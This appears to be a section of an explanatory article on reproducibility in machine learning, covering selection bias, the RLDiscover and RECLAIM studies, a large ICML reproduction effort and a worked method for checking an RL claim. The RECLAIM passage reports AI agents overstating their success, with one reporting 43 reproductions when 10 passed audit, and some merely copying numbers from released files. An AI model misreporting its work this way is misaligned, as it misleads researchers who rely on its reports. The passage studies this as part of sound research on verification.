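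Sharing of code and data has clearly become much more common. Among the experimental papers that Coakley and colleagues examined, the share with both open code and open data rose from 11 per cent in 2014 to 64 per cent in 2024. They estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28 to 64 per cent over the same period, but they did not rerun any experiments. Their estimate relies on *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024), in which researchers reproduced 6 of 7 papers with code and data and 5 of 15 with data only. These samples are so small that the 95 per cent intervals run from about 49 to 97 per cent for the first group and from 15 to 58 per cent for the second, so the estimated rise in reproducibility is a rough guess. The researchers also mention another team that reproduced only two of eight language-processing papers, using open code and data.

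### Why winners need a second test

Reporting the best of several scores, as CURL and SUNRISE did, makes a method look better than it is. Pineau showed that reporting the best three of ten runs also makes a method's results look less variable. Trying many versions of a method and keeping the one that scores highest creates the same bias.

The size of this selection bias depends on how much the candidates really differ and how noisy the test is. Suppose the candidates' true scores follow a bell curve with mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$, and the test adds random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. A candidate that scored $x$ then has an expected true score of

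$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}(x - m)$$

If the average score is 60 and the standard deviation is 3 for true scores and 4 for noise, a winner that scored 70 has an expected true score of only $60 + \frac{9}{25} \times 10 = 63.6$. Researchers can avoid this overestimate by choosing the winner with one set of runs and reporting its score from another.

In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) did this after an unusually large search. They had a language model write new versions of the RL algorithms DQN, PPO and SAC (which is common in simulated robotics). Each search tried about 230 programs. They trained all of them briefly with one seed, the more promising ones for longer with two seeds, and five finalists fully with three. Each search took about 87 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor), compared with about 1,330 if they had fully trained every candidate.

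Li and colleagues then trained the winning programs again for nine PPO and DQN tasks, and rightly reported the new scores. Seven scored lower than they had during selection, by 0.001 to 0.071 on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 1, and two scored higher. Without any bias, at least seven of nine would score lower about 9 per cent of the time, so this is only modest evidence of the expected bias.

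New runs can also mislead if there are only a few. In MountainCar, a car must build momentum to climb a hill, and a score of −200 means failure. The winning program averaged −178.6 over three seeds and −144.9 over ten. Each run either solved the task or failed completely, and the three-seed sample happened to include two failures.

A second test also does not correct for a weak baseline. On nine simulated walking and running tasks, Li and colleagues found a median gain of 20.1 per cent over their own version of SAC. When they started the search from stronger public versions and compared the winners with those, the median gain was 2.6 per cent. Six of these nine gains were smaller than the combined spread between seeds, but all nine were positive, so a small average improvement is still plausible.

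### AI agents as checkers

Few researchers have time to repeat other people's experiments, so several groups have tried giving the work to AI agents. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested four agents on 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers from across machine learning. For each paper, they set in advance one result to reproduce, how close the agent had to get and how much computing it could use. They chose the experiment that needed the least computing but still supported the paper's main claim. One target was an accuracy of 79.42 per cent at classifying satellite images.

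Each agent tried each paper once, using the paper and any materials released with it. The table shows the result of the most successful agent in each group.

| What the authors released | What the agent had to do | Papers | Reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | Run or evaluate the model | 34 | 14 (41%) |
| Code and data | Train the model, then evaluate it | 33 | 9 (27%) |
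| No code | Write the method from the paper | 33 | 5 (15%) |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash did best in the first two groups and Muse Spark 1.2 in the third. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's drop from 41 per cent with full releases to 12 per cent without code is statistically significant, but its drop to 27 per cent is not.

Computing power was seldom the obstacle, since failed attempts used on average 29 per cent of their computing budget. In 63 of the 400 attempts, the agent wrote its own version of the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. In 46 it ran the wrong experiment, and in 9 it only repeated a number from the released files. Successful agents usually ran the authors' main program. When they had to rebuild something, they compared its results with a published figure before using much computing time on it.

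The agents' own reports did not reliably show whether they had succeeded. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 reproductions, but only 10 of its attempts passed the audit. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, performed the audit by tracing each number to the program run that produced it and sometimes recalculating scores from saved outputs. Its verdicts mostly agreed with those of three human graders (an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement).

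These rates do not measure how many papers are wrong. In 76 attempts, the agent ran a faithful experiment and still missed the target. Without a human reproduction for comparison, Salunkhe and colleagues cannot tell whether the agent, chance, the hardware or the paper was responsible. The rates also do not show the limits of AI agents, because the team left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models to save money. A confirmed reproduction cost only $66 on average, including the failed attempts, so routine checks of small experiments are realistic.

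Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, organised a much larger effort on papers from ICML 2026. Abid reported in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers in 19 days and fully reproduced 266. An automated judge marked at least one claim as false or contested in 23 per cent of the papers, but independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. Failed reproductions should also be checked. According to Dong and colleagues, the organisers withdrew a verdict against one paper after finding that the checker had compared running times in different units.

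### When retraining costs too much

Each target in *RECLAIM* needed at most 96 hours on one H100, a powerful graphics processor, or about $190 at the $2 an hour that Salunkhe and colleagues assumed. Of the 48 attempts at the most expensive group of papers, one succeeded. At the same hourly price, repeating NVIDIA's 16,000 GPU-hours of prolonged RL on a small model would cost about $32,000, and ten repeats about $320,000. Most universities could not come close to affording such experiments on the largest language models.

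Outsiders can still test much of what such a model does. If they can use it, they can try new problems, vary the prompt, ask each question many times and check whether it completes test questions from memory. They can check some results, such as the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, without access to the model.

Outsiders can also check training logs instead of repeating the full training, as an agent did for some papers at the conference MLSys 2026, using logs that authors had supplied. A reviewer can find mismatches between the logged scores and the published ones, but cannot tell from the logs how a second run would have gone. A smaller version of the experiment can test whether the method works at that scale, though a failure there would not refute a claim about a much larger model.

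A laboratory that does not want to release its pre-RL model could let an independent group send test questions to both that model and the RL-trained version. This would cost very little compared with the training.

### Checking a claim step by step

Suppose a team announces that RL "improves mathematical reasoning by 20 points". Its language model's score rose from 50 to 70 per cent on a test of 500 problems. The team has released its code, its training problems, the model's weights from before and after RL, and all the model's answers. A researcher could check the claim as follows.

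1. **Restate the claim.** The team measured the accuracy of one trained model on one test, with one attempt per problem, one prompt and one answer extractor. "Improves mathematical reasoning" also implies that another training run would give a similar gain, that the untrained model had a fair test, and that the gain extends to other problems.

2. **Find the runs and intervals.** The paper's appendix lists three runs, which scored 70, 66 and 65. The team announced the best one. The average is 67, so the gain is 17 points instead of 20. Bootstrap intervals are too narrow with three runs, so the researcher uses the standard formula for small samples, $\bar{x} \pm t\,s/\sqrt{n}$, where $\bar{x}$ is the average, $s$ the standard deviation and $n$ the number of runs. With $s = 2.65$ and $t = 4.30$, the result is 67 ± 6.6. She trains the model five more times and gets 68, 67, 65, 66 and 69. The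 average of all eight is still 67, but the interval narrows to ± 1.5.

3. **Rescore the baseline.** The team's extractor accepted only answers in a box. A more flexible extractor, applied to the saved answers, raises the untrained model from 50 to 57 per cent and the trained average from 67 to 68. The researcher then tests both with a clearer prompt, which she chose on separate problems so that selection would not flatter the baseline. The scores are now 60 and 68, a gain of 8 points.

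4. **Inspect the overlap between training and test problems.** She finds that 100 of the 500 test problems also appear in the training set. Accuracy rose from 80 to 92 per cent on these and from 55 to 62 per cent on the other 400. The shared problems may simply be easier, but the gain of 7 points on the others is the safer estimate. In a typical run, $b = 48$ of those 400 answers changed from wrong to right and $c = 20$ from right to wrong. The standard error of the gain is

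   $$\frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}}{n} = \frac{\sqrt{68 - 28^2/400}}{400} \approx 0.020$$

   where $n$ is now the number of problems. That gives an interval of about 3 to 11 points for the uncertainty from the choice of problems. Using only the two percentages, she would have had to accept an interval of about 0 to 14.

5. **Test outside the training conditions.** On 200 competition problems published after the training, accuracy rises from 41 to 45 per cent, with 22 answers changing for the better and 14 for the worse. The interval runs from −2 to 10 points, so the gain is uncertain. On 1,000 law questions, the score is 52 per cent before and after, with 110 changes in each direction. The interval of −3 to 3 points rules out a large gain there.

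6. **Narrow the claim.** The evidence supports this version: "With a suitable prompt, the training raises accuracy on the first attempt by about 7 points on problems like those in the test." It leaves open whether the gain extends to newer competition problems. To claim that the correct rewards caused the gain, the team would also need a control run with random rewards. To claim a new ability, it would need to show that the untrained model still fails those problems when given many attempts.
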